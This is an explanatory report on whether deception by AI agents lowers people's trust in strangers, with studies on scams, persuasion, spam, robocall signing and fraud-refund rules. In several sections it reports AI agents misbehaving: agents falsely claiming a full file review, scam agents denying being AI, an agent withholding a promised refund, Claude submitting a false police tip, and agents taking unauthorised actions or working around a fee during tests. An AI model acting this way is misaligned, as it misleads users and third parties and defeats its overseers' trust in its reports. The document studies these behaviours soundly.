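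The effect of the bot label also makes the harm from deception harder to measure. If merely dealing with a bot makes people less cooperative afterwards, honest agents will cause some of this harm too. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people feel less empathy towards bots, and that this lingers. An AI can also damage relations between people while becoming more trusted itself. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants imagined asking an AI about a conflict with another person. When it flattered them, their willingness to repair the relationship dropped by 1.3 points, from a baseline of about 5.1, and their moral trust in the AI rose by 0.6.

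### The missing experiment

None of these experiments had an AI lie to people and then measured how much those people trusted a human stranger. Such an experiment would need several groups to separate the effect of being lied to from the effects of losing money, dealing with a machine, and knowing that it is a machine.

| First partner | What participants believe | What the group is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
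| Honest human | It was a human | Baseline |
| Honest AI agent | It was an AI | Effect of dealing with AI at all |
| Lying human | It was a human | Ordinary carry-over between people |
| Lying AI agent | It was an AI | Carry-over from a known machine |
| Lying AI agent | It was a human | Carry-over when people mistake the agent for a person |
| None, but the same loss | It was bad luck | Effect of losing money |

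The most important comparison is between the two groups with a lying agent. Labels would prevent most of the damage if trust in humans fell only among those who thought the agent was a person. If trust fell equally in both groups, labels would do little to protect generalized trust, although they could still help people avoid fraud.

Researchers would need to ask about generalized trust some weeks beforehand, so that the question didn't make participants suspicious. Afterwards, participants would each play a trust game with a new human and answer the survey question in both common wordings, which would help separate distrust from caution. They should also guess how much strangers return. Comparing these guesses with real returns would show whether their distrust was accurate. Repeating these measures after one month and six months would show whether the effect fades, as it did for fraud victims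 in China.

The experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05, the size of the fall in trust after the newspaper quiz, would require about 6,300 per group, or nearly 38,000 in all. Measuring trust beforehand would reduce these numbers somewhat. The group that mistook the agent for a human also poses an ethical problem. Researchers normally tell participants about a deception as soon as a study ends, but here they would have to wait until the last measurement, so some people would spend six months believing that a person had lied to them.

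## Tests and incident records: how often AI agents deceive people

Deception by AI agents can lower generalized trust only if people experience it or hear about it, so the harm depends partly on how often agents deceive. Nobody has measured that rate across real encounters. Researchers have measured how well AI deceives people when instructed to, and how often it misleads them without being told to. These need to be considered separately because the amount of deception on instruction depends mostly on how many fraudsters use AI.

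### Deception that an operator orders

Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, reported that a chatbot had beaten a human scammer in a simulated investment scam. The experiment comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, in which university staff with six hours of training in tactics from real scam playbooks played the human scammers.

Romance-baiting is a scam in which fraudsters befriend someone by text for weeks and then steer them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. In the experiment, 22 volunteers texted two strangers on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with typos, delays and offline hours added to make it text like a person. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which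 stood in for the fake platform. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about 10 people) and the human persuaded 18% (about 4). Volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The result on trust is firmer than the result on compliance. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap in compliance at least this large would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, which may explain part of the gap. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Experienced scammers might have done better than the staff, but newer AI models might also have done better, since both models were already old by 2026.

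Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. The researchers also gave the agent's instructions to three models and asked each, in several ways, whether it was an AI. The models denied it all 300 times.

Real scammers mostly use AI to help human workers rather than as an independent agent, so their victims have usually dealt with a person. The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI in their daily work, mainly to translate and polish messages and to draft replies. Nobody described an AI that built a victim's trust entirely on its own. Trafficked workers still cost less than the AI would, and senior staff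 handled the final request for money themselves. Falling AI prices could quickly reduce the role of human workers, since 87% of the staff in one compound division held scripted text conversations.

Larger experiments have tested persuasion, which need not involve deception. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, summarises dozens of its studies with over 80,000 participants. One of them, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations. Coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length,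 which suggests that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information faster.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing deception. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI could move belief substantially in either direction. People who talked to the AI promoting the conspiracy then reported more trust in AI than those who talked to the one debunking it. So successful deception can raise trust in AI, at least until someone exposes it. A later correction reversed the effect on belief, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, so whether an operator can get an AI to deceive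 people also depends on which model they have access to.

These experiments measure ability, which is a poor guide to how often AI agents deceive people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably hasn't carried over either. A fraudster's agent must first get a stranger to reply, a step that isn't needed in studies because the volunteers have already agreed to talk.

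Official fraud statistics can't easily fill the gap, because they rely on what victims report. A victim of the agent in the WhatsApp experiment would have reported a dishonest friend rather than an AI, and some victims of ordinary fraud will wrongly blame AI. The number of complaints that mention AI therefore partly reflects how much people suspect AI, and it could rise even if fraudsters' use of AI did not.

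### Deception nobody ordered

The best data on deception that nobody instructed concern agents that misreport their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. The requests were neutral, every job was feasible, and the files fit within the amount of text each model could handle at once. They then compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had received at least one line unique to it.

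| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Of 1,140 runs, 55% ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either made a false claim about its review or didn't disclose that the review was incomplete. Which models look worst depends on whether these omissions count. Grok-4.6 made few false claims, but it failed to disclose an incomplete review in more than half of its runs. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Agents covered more files when the researchers required them to delegate work to other agents,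 but most reports on the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

Some of these reports may be mistakes. Smyth and colleagues deliberately did not judge intent, so their figure includes agents that had lost track of what they had read. They also cite the view that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. If so, a false claim of completion serves a goal and counts as deception. The 55% is therefore best treated as an upper limit for deception in this kind of job.

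The person misled here is the agent's own user, who has more reason to distrust the software than to distrust strangers. But users can pass false reports on to other people. For example, an agent might skip half the files in an audit of a firm's payment system and report the audit as complete. If the firm then tells its customers in good faith that the system has been audited, they will be misled too. If a fault later reveals the truth, they will probably blame the firm.

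Data from ordinary use are scarcer and harder to interpret. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which 22.6% of the episodes of misbehaviour were inaccurate self-reporting. The share of sessions affected depends on how common those episodes were. If, for example, one session in ten contained one episode, about 2% of sessions would involve inaccurate self-reporting.

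Tests in which agents deal with customers or trading partners usually give the agent a target to reach. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models were told to stay truthful. An honest firm could produce the same result by rewarding whatever gets customers to buy. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, reported that it had told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance of a vending-machine business. The model promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it.

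The highest rates come from scenarios about deception. *OpenDeception* tested 14 models on 50 cases drawn from real-world deception, with AI also playing the users. For most models, over 90% of conversations in which the agent had a goal showed deceptive intent, and stronger models tended to do worse. *OpenDeception* inferred intent from the agent's written reasoning, so the rates include attempts that may not have deceived anyone.

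### The Philadelphia tip

One incident shows how deception that nobody ordered can reach the public unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On the police site, it chose to fill in the tip form.

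Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page contained no description of a culprit. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

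The false statement counts as deception, not just an error, because it helped the model complete its task, even though nobody asked it to lie. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases, such as models working around a fee to reach data, and judges that all had minimal impact.

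Anyone counting AI deceptions in Philadelphia before 7 October would have missed this one. The police had no reason to link the tip they received to an AI, and Anthropic took months to find its log. If a detective had read the tip, he would probably have blamed a hoaxer, and so thought worse of people because of something an AI did. A tip line also relies on strangers being honest, so if agents sent many such tips, police might take genuine witnesses less seriously without ever learning why the tips had got worse.

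### From test rates to real encounters

These percentages don't measure the deception rate *d* in the worked example, which is the share of a person's encounters with agents in which the agent deceives. Testers look for situations in which deception is likely, since they would learn little from a test that almost never produced it. For example, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether models will run an advance-fee scam in an online marketplace, and its prompt plainly describes the scam. Most real calls and chats give an agent much less reason to deceive, though some, such as high-pressure sales, may give it more.

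The file reviews can illustrate how much the overall rate of deception depends on the mix of situations. Suppose agents mislead people in 55% of the encounters that resemble those reviews and in 0.1% of all others. If such encounters make up 2% of the total, agents mislead people 1.2% of the time overall. If they make up 20%, the figure is 11%. In the worked example, where half of all strangers are agents, trust stops being worthwhile when agents deceive people 7.5% of the time, which lies between those two rates. That threshold also assumes that each deception does 20 times as much harm as an honest dealing does good, and a false claim to have read a file rarely harms a stranger that much.

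The choice of denominator can change a rate enormously. AISI's *Incident Report* found agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single cybersecurity test, in which AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers break-ins to real computer systems, not deception, but it draws on an unusually large number of records. Its first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 records of security tests where the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth in a set of records that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of work, and found the same four and nothing else as severe, or one in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but neither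 can be used to predict how an agent will behave when it phones someone.

A small share of dishonest operators could also account for a large share of the contacts people receive, because a single fraudster's agent can contact thousands of people a day while an honest firm's agent waits for customers to call. People whose phone numbers the fraudsters have would encounter far more deception than average.

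Successful deception mostly goes unrecorded, because the person deceived doesn't know and a dishonest operator won't publish its logs. Clumsy agents are therefore overrepresented in the deception people notice, and the share they notice may fall as agents improve. Incident counts could then stay flat while deception grew. They could also rise only because companies searched their logs more carefully, as Anthropic did in 2026.

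Researchers could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of real conversations and checking each agent's statements against its own records, as Smyth and colleagues did with file reviews. The companies that run agents have the necessary data, but a sample from honest companies would cover only deception they did not order. Researchers would need a separate method to measure fraud, such as setting up phone numbers and accounts to attract it.

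### Suspicion among readers and forum members

People have begun to suspect AI use without knowing how common it is. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026. Of these critical reviews, 4.4% accused the book's author of using AI to write it. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37) for books about generative AI and averaged about 3% across the other seven categories, the highest of which was gardening at 5.7%.

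Some reviewers had good evidence. Several readers of the same book would independently report passages that looked like ChatGPT answers, or an author who didn't seem to exist. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, so an honest author who writes blandly can attract the accusation, much as Airbnb hosts did in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Readers' judgement of style is a weak safeguard. In experiments Dibia cites, people correctly distinguished AI-written self-descriptions from human ones only 50% to 52% of the time.

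The study can't show how many readers are suspicious, because it deliberately sampled unhappy reviewers, mostly those whose reviews other customers had voted helpful. It also can't show whether suspicion is growing, because it has no earlier figures. Still, the accusations are concentrated where readers have most reason to expect AI, which is some evidence that suspicion doesn't spread far. A reader who doubts one self-published guide to ChatGPT may not have come to doubt authors in general, or strangers.

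Suspicion on Reddit followed an actual deception. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly been running AI accounts there. The forum has about 3.8 million members, who invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. Some posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers had another model guess the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts so the argument could be tailored to that person.

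Forum members credited the accounts with changing their minds more than 100 times. In a draft of their results, the researchers wrote that nobody had suggested AI might have written the comments. As in Philadelphia, the deception came out because the people responsible disclosed it, in this case to the moderators after the experiment had ended.

The moderators, whose rules already banned undisclosed AI comments, complained to the university and asked it to block publication of the results. Many members were angry that researchers had experimented on them without consent. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

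Members directed much of their anger at the researchers and the university, and having someone specific to blame may have limited their distrust of other users. But they also learned that they had failed to spot AI accounts for months, which gives them a reason to doubt any stranger on the forum, including honest ones. The angry replies aren't enough to judge how widely this doubt spread, because they came only from members who felt strongly enough to write. Members publicly mark comments that change their minds, so researchers could compare how often they did this before and after the disclosure, using a similar forum to account for other changes. A fall would suggest that members had become less willing to be persuaded by strangers, although it wouldn't show whether they thought less of people or only suspected more bots.

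## Phone calls, email and text messages: what automated deception did and which checks helped

People used software to deceive strangers in bulk long before AI agents could hold a conversation. Spam programs, robocall diallers and bulk text services reach millions of people for very little money, and recipients usually can't tell who is contacting them. AI agents can also reply, which makes them more dangerous. But email, phone and text fraud have lasted long enough to show how people react when deception becomes common on a channel, and which checks help.

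### Email

Spam costs other people far more than it earns spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue cost other people about $100. The true ratio may be higher, because the costs cover one country and the revenue covers the whole world. Most of the cost came from the time people spent deleting messages and the money firms spent on filters and servers, not from stolen money.

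Hardly anyone bought what spammers advertised. In 2008 the computer scientist Chris Kanich and his colleagues took over part of a spam network and had it advertise a fake online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than $8 per million emails.

Filters work well against a business with such thin margins. If a million emails cost $4 to send and bring in $8, a filter that blocks half of the messages that used to reach inboxes cuts revenue to $4 and eliminates the profit. Email providers judge a message by its wording, the sender's past behaviour and whether other users have reported it, so one person's report protects many others. They also check whether a message came from the domain it names. Rao and Reiley note that spam would have cost much more without private spending on such technology.

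Email stayed usable because filters spared people from having to judge most unknown senders, even though people had no more reason to trust those senders than before. But filters can send honest messages to the junk folder, especially those from new senders with no record.

AI agents could weaken this defence by wording every message differently and conversing with anyone who replies. If these conversations raised revenue from $8 to $80 per million emails, a filter would have to block 95% of messages, rather than half, to remove the profit. This calculation ignores the cost of running the conversations.

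### Phone calls

Phone companies can't filter calls in the same way, because the phone rings before the caller has said anything. Internet calling made calls almost free and let callers display any number they liked, such as a bank's or one from the recipient's own town. According to figures from the call-screening company Hiya, reported by AppleWorld.Today (2019), Americans received 26.3 billion robocalls in 2018 and 25.3 billion spam calls in the first half of 2019. They answered fewer than half of all calls.

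People protected themselves by not answering calls from strangers. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) reports that in July 2020, eight in ten Americans said they generally didn't answer their mobile phone when an unknown number called. This is pooling, since honest strangers' calls go unanswered along with fraudsters' calls.

Pew asked about calls from unknown numbers because health workers were then phoning strangers to warn them that they might have caught Covid-19. Contact tracing depends on speed, and a call from an unfamiliar number was often the first step. Pew Research Center's *The Challenges of Contact Tracing as U.S. Battles COVID-19* (2020) shows that many people who don't answer unknown numbers do listen to voicemail, which limited the harm from missed calls.

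Pollsters lost respondents too. The response rate in Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012 and 6% in 2018. Robocalls can explain only part of this decline, since most of it came before they increased sharply. Calls from doctors, employers and relatives with a new number can also go unanswered. ConsumerAffairs' *Why Americans are letting calls go to voicemail* describes a survey in which 82% of Americans said worry about scams led them to ignore even important calls. That figure is hard to interpret, because someone who ignores a call often doesn't know whether it was important.

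The main American remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing caller identity. Congress ordered phone companies to adopt it in 2019, and the largest had to do so by June 2021. It works like this:

1. A customer makes a call, and her phone company grades it. Grade A means that the company knows the customer and knows she is entitled to use the number on display. Grade B means that it knows the customer but not whether the number is hers to use. Grade C means that it knows only where the call entered its network, for example at a gateway from abroad.
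2. The company writes a short digital record with the number on display, the number she dialled, the time and the grade. It signs the record with a secret key that only it holds.
3. The record travels with the call.
4. The recipient's phone company looks up the first company's public certificate and checks the signature. If somebody has changed the number or copied the record from an older call, the check fails.
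5. The recipient's company then lets the call through, blocks it, or labels it on the screen as verified or as likely spam.

A valid signature shows which company vouched for the call and how confident it was about the number, but not whether the caller is telling the truth. A fraudster who rents a number openly can get an A, the highest attestation level.

The records also get lost on the way. A call often crosses several networks, and older phone lines that don't use internet technology can't carry the records. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, measures the calls that arrive at phone companies using its products. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, 30.1% of calls arrived with a grade A signature, 3.3% with B and 8.3% with C, and the other 58% had no signature. TransNexus suspects in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) that some providers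 deliberately send calls over old lines so that nobody can trace them.

Call signing is much more common among the biggest companies. TNS, another firm that sells call screening, found that they signed 86% of the calls between them in 2024, but that the signed share among other companies fell by nearly 25%, which TNS (2025) also attributes to old lines. Robocallers seem to have moved to the smaller companies, where fewer calls are signed. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) found that the seven largest American carriers were the source of 2% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2023, down from 8% a year earlier. Because these figures are shares, the total number of robocalls may not have fallen.

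There has been little sign of improvement since. By early 2026, TNS (2026) was warning that even grade A had become less reliable. One reason is the SIM box, a rack of ordinary SIM cards that makes bulk calls look like calls from local mobile customers. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows that the number of signed robocalls stayed roughly level over six months at all three grades. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, proposed stricter grading in May 2026 in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). It also proposed cutting off providers that enable illegal calls.

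Officials and some companies say that scam calls have fallen a great deal. The trade publication Commsrisk points out that this is hard to reconcile with how many scam calls and messages Americans report getting in a Pew survey. Most measurements come from firms that sell remedies, so neither side has good independent data. There is also no evidence that Americans have gone back to answering calls from unknown numbers.

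Partial coverage may explain why. If nearly every honest call carried a signature, people could safely ignore unsigned calls. But 58% of calls are unsigned, so someone who ignored them would miss a large share of honest callers and still get some fraudulent calls signed with an A.

### Text messages in Singapore

Companies often send texts under a name instead of a number. For years anyone could use any name, and phones placed fake messages in the same thread as the real company's. Around the end of 2021, fraudsters used this to pose as the Singaporean bank OCBC and took about S$13.7 million from 790 customers.

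Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began a trial register of sender names in August 2021 and launched the full version in March 2022. Organisations register their names, and phone companies block texts that use those names without permission. More than 120 organisations had joined by August 2022, according to IMDA (2022). Registration became compulsory in January 2023, and phones began showing texts from unregistered names under the label "Likely-SCAM".

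IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* reports that text scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But that comparison starts at a peak, during the OCBC fraud, that would have passed even without a register. IMDA also reports that texts accounted for 10% of all scam reports in 2021 and about 8% in the second quarter of 2022. If the total number of reports had stayed the same, reports of text scams would have fallen by only a fifth.

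The register also did little about fraud in other channels. Singapore recorded no fall in scams overall until 2025, when cases dropped from 51,501 to 37,308 and losses fell by 17.9%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Scams by people posing as government officials still rose by 123.6% that year. A register can stop scammers from texting under the name of a bank or ministry, but not from phoning and claiming to work there.

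Although the register covers only text messages, it has an advantage over American caller ID. It includes every company that sends texts under a name, so a missing registration is a reason for suspicion. Singapore could enforce registration more easily than the United States because it has only a few phone companies.

### Bank transfers in Britain

Since 2020, British banks have been introducing a check at the moment of payment that compares the name a customer types with the name on the recipient's account and warns the customer if they differ. This helps when a fraudster poses as someone's builder and emails "new bank details", because the name on the account won't match the builder's. It doesn't help when the fraudster sells a nonexistent puppy using the account holder's real name, or persuades the victim to ignore the warning.

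In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) added refund rules for authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money. Banks must refund eligible victims up to £85,000, and the victim's bank and the fraudster's bank each pay half. The split matters because the fraudster's bank previously had little reason to care what its customer was doing.

The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compared the first year of the rules with 2023.

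| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on payments abroad (not covered) | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses through cryptocurrency exchanges (not covered) | £59 million | £153 million |

The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after adjusting for seasonal patterns. Prevention and paperwork cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, so the measured benefits exceeded the costs by £17 million to £29 million a year.

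The rules applied to every bank at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Frontier Economics relies partly on comparing the banks with each other. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. The banks with the most to lose under the new rules improved the most. Unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, which weakens this evidence, but managers also told the reviewers that the prospect of paying refunds had driven their spending, and one said the industry was more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

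Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses on payments abroad rose by £39 million, more than half the amount by which losses to domestic scams fell, though the two figures count scams by different dates. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges had been growing since well before the rules began. The review couldn't yet assess investment scams, because victims can take more than a year to report them.

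There is little sign so far that expecting a refund makes people less careful, as critics of refunds worry it will. Banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and only 24% of consumers had heard of the refund rules, so the rules can hardly have changed how most of them behave. In PSR's *APP Fraud Survey* (2024), which predates the rules, 65% of victims who got money back said that fraud had made them more vigilant, compared with 46% of those who got none back.

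The rules remain in place. By March 2026 banks had returned £316 million, or 88% of the losses the rules cover (PSR, 2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026. One gap is that banks pay for fraud that mostly starts elsewhere. In 2025, 66% of cases began online and 17% with a call or text, according to the banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026).

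### Whether distrust stayed in the channel

American phone users are the clearest case of distrust that stayed within the channel where it began. In 2020, eight in ten Americans weren't answering unknown numbers, yet 53% told Pew that most people can be trusted, about the same as two years earlier. Most of the people who ignored these calls had learned that unknown numbers usually aren't worth answering, but they can't have concluded that strangers in general are dishonest.

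The evidence from British fraud victims is more mixed. PSR's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) asked 506 people who had been defrauded since November 2024 how the fraud had changed them.

| Subject | Less trust or confidence | More |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying from unfamiliar retailers | 44% | 14% |
| Social media companies | 38% | 15% |
| Buying from online-only businesses | 27% | 18% |
| Online marketplaces | 24% | 19% |
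| Paying in person with cash | 10% | 28% |
| Their own bank | 10% | 42% |

Among these victims, 49% agreed that they trusted other people less since the fraud, the same share as in the 2024 survey. Their other changes in trust seem more closely tied to the fraud itself. Most had paid for goods that never came or weren't genuine, and they became most wary of the places where that happens. Their trust in their banks, which often refunded them, rose on balance.

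The 49% figure may not accurately measure how many people lost trust. People were agreeing with a ready-made statement, which tends to inflate the numbers, and victims' reports of how their trust changed don't match their current views. Far more victims said their trust in their bank had risen than said it had fallen, yet 90% of victims trusted their bank, compared with 91% of all adults. And 50% of victims trusted social media companies, compared with 31% of all adults, even though many victims said their trust had dropped. More trusting people may be more likely to become victims, which would hide some of the loss. The panel surveys from China and Germany avoid this problem by measuring trust before and after. The Chinese survey found a temporary fall, and the German survey found no detectable fall.

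Even if the 49% were accurate, the effect on trust across the country would be small. In the part of the 2025 survey that represents all adults, 73 of 1,012 people (7%) had fallen victim in about nine months. If half of those victims came to trust others less, that would be 3.5% of adults, most of whom would probably still give the same yes-or-no answer about whether most people can be trusted.

Refunds may protect trust in people as well as in banks. In 2025, 58% of victims who got nothing back said they trusted others less, which implies about 43% among the rest. But the gap was only four points in 2024 (52% against 48%), and victims who get refunds may differ in other ways, such as having lost money to a less personal scam.

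Warnings and training may also cause distrust, because they remind people how common fraud is. A course can make someone better at telling fake messages from genuine ones, or just more suspicious of all messages. Suppose she gets 10 fake messages and 90 genuine ones, and before the course she rejects 6 of the fakes and 27 of the genuine ones. If she rejects 8 fakes afterwards, she has become more discerning if she also rejects only 18 genuine messages, but more suspicious if she rejects 45. A US trial of training against impostor scams helped people both spot impostors and trust genuine messages. Teaching people about deception therefore doesn't have to lower trust, at least when the lesson includes what honest messages look like. The newspaper quiz on AI images, which mostly showed readers how bad they were at the task, slightly lowered their trust in news.

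### The same checks applied to AI

Most of these remedies identify who is calling, texting or taking the money. Proposals for AI agents take a similar approach, and the simplest is to require agents to say that they are AI.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. AI-generated sound, images, video and text must carry a mark that software can read, and organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must generally say so. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), although a late amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. The European Commission adopted guidelines on the Article 50 duties only on 20 July, and the accompanying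 code of practice on marking content is voluntary, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL, *AI Act update*, 2026). It is too early for evidence on whether the duties work.

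California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is much narrower. It bans using a bot online to mislead Californians about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to make a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law would not have covered the University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit even if every reader had lived in California, because the accounts were not trying to sell anything or influence a vote. For phone calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that robocalls with AI voices need the same prior consent as robocalls with recorded voices.

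Experiments show that disclosure makes people trust honest users somewhat less. It can also make people who don't disclose look worse. In the worked example, when agents deceive 10% of the time, 1,000 strangers include 10 deceptive humans and 50 deceptive agents. If every honest agent discloses what it is and every deceptive one poses as human, the 450 labelled agents are all safe to deal with. But the other 550 strangers include all 60 deceivers, so 11% of apparent humans deceive, up from 6% of strangers without labels and more than twice the 4.8% threshold. A disclosure law that only honest operators obey therefore makes it riskier to trust anyone who seems human, unless humans can prove they are human.

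Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described personhood credentials in 2024. Under their proposal, an issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person and doesn't already have a credential, then puts one on her phone. When she joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site can confirm that a person is behind the account without identifying her, and can limit her to one account. This would prevent a fraudster from running thousands of accounts on the site by himself.

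A credential shows that a real person obtained it, but that person may be dishonest, or may have sold it or given it to an agent. In the worked example, if all 500 humans had credentials, only 2% of credential holders would deceive. If 15 of the 50 deceptive agents also got credentials, the share of deceptive holders would pass the threshold again. As with any verified channel, honest people who couldn't get a credential would be worse off.

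Agent identifiers tie each AI agent to whoever runs it. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI systems carry IDs, and companies have since begun building ways for agents to sign their requests to websites. The method resembles STIR/SHAKEN, except that the key belongs to the agent's operator instead of a phone company. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had signed the tip it sent to the Philadelphia police, the signature would not have shown that the tip was false, but the police could have seen at once that it came from an AI and whom to call about it, instead of learning this 81 days later.

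Content provenance does something similar for pictures, video and sound. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed a file. Anyone can check whether the file has changed since. The record can't show whether somebody staged the scene or wrote a misleading caption, and it often disappears when people upload the file. As long as most genuine files have no record, a missing one is only weak evidence that a file is fake, as with a missing signature on a phone call.

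| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure under EU Article 50 | That a labelled agent or file is AI | That an unlabelled one is human, or that a labelled one is truthful | Compulsory since August 2026 |
| Disclosure under California's bot law | That a labelled account is a bot | The same | Compulsory since 2019, for sales and elections |
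| Personhood credential | That a real person obtained it | Who is using it now, and whether they are honest | Voluntary |
| Agent identifier | Which operator's key signed a message | Whether the message is true | Mostly voluntary |
| Content provenance | Who signed a file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the content is misleading | Voluntary for genuine recordings; the EU requires marks on AI content |

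None of these checks would stop an identified agent from lying, and much of the deception that nobody orders would come from identified agents. A firm's booking agent could announce that it is an AI, sign its messages with the firm's key and still falsely tell callers that only one appointment is left. The British refund rules are a more useful precedent for this kind of lie. They reduced fraud by making banks reimburse deceived customers, even though customers learned nothing new about the strangers they were paying. An agent identifier could support a similar rule by showing which operator to charge, but it would do little on its own if the operator lost nothing when its agent lied.

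## Historical record: institutions that restored trust after fraud

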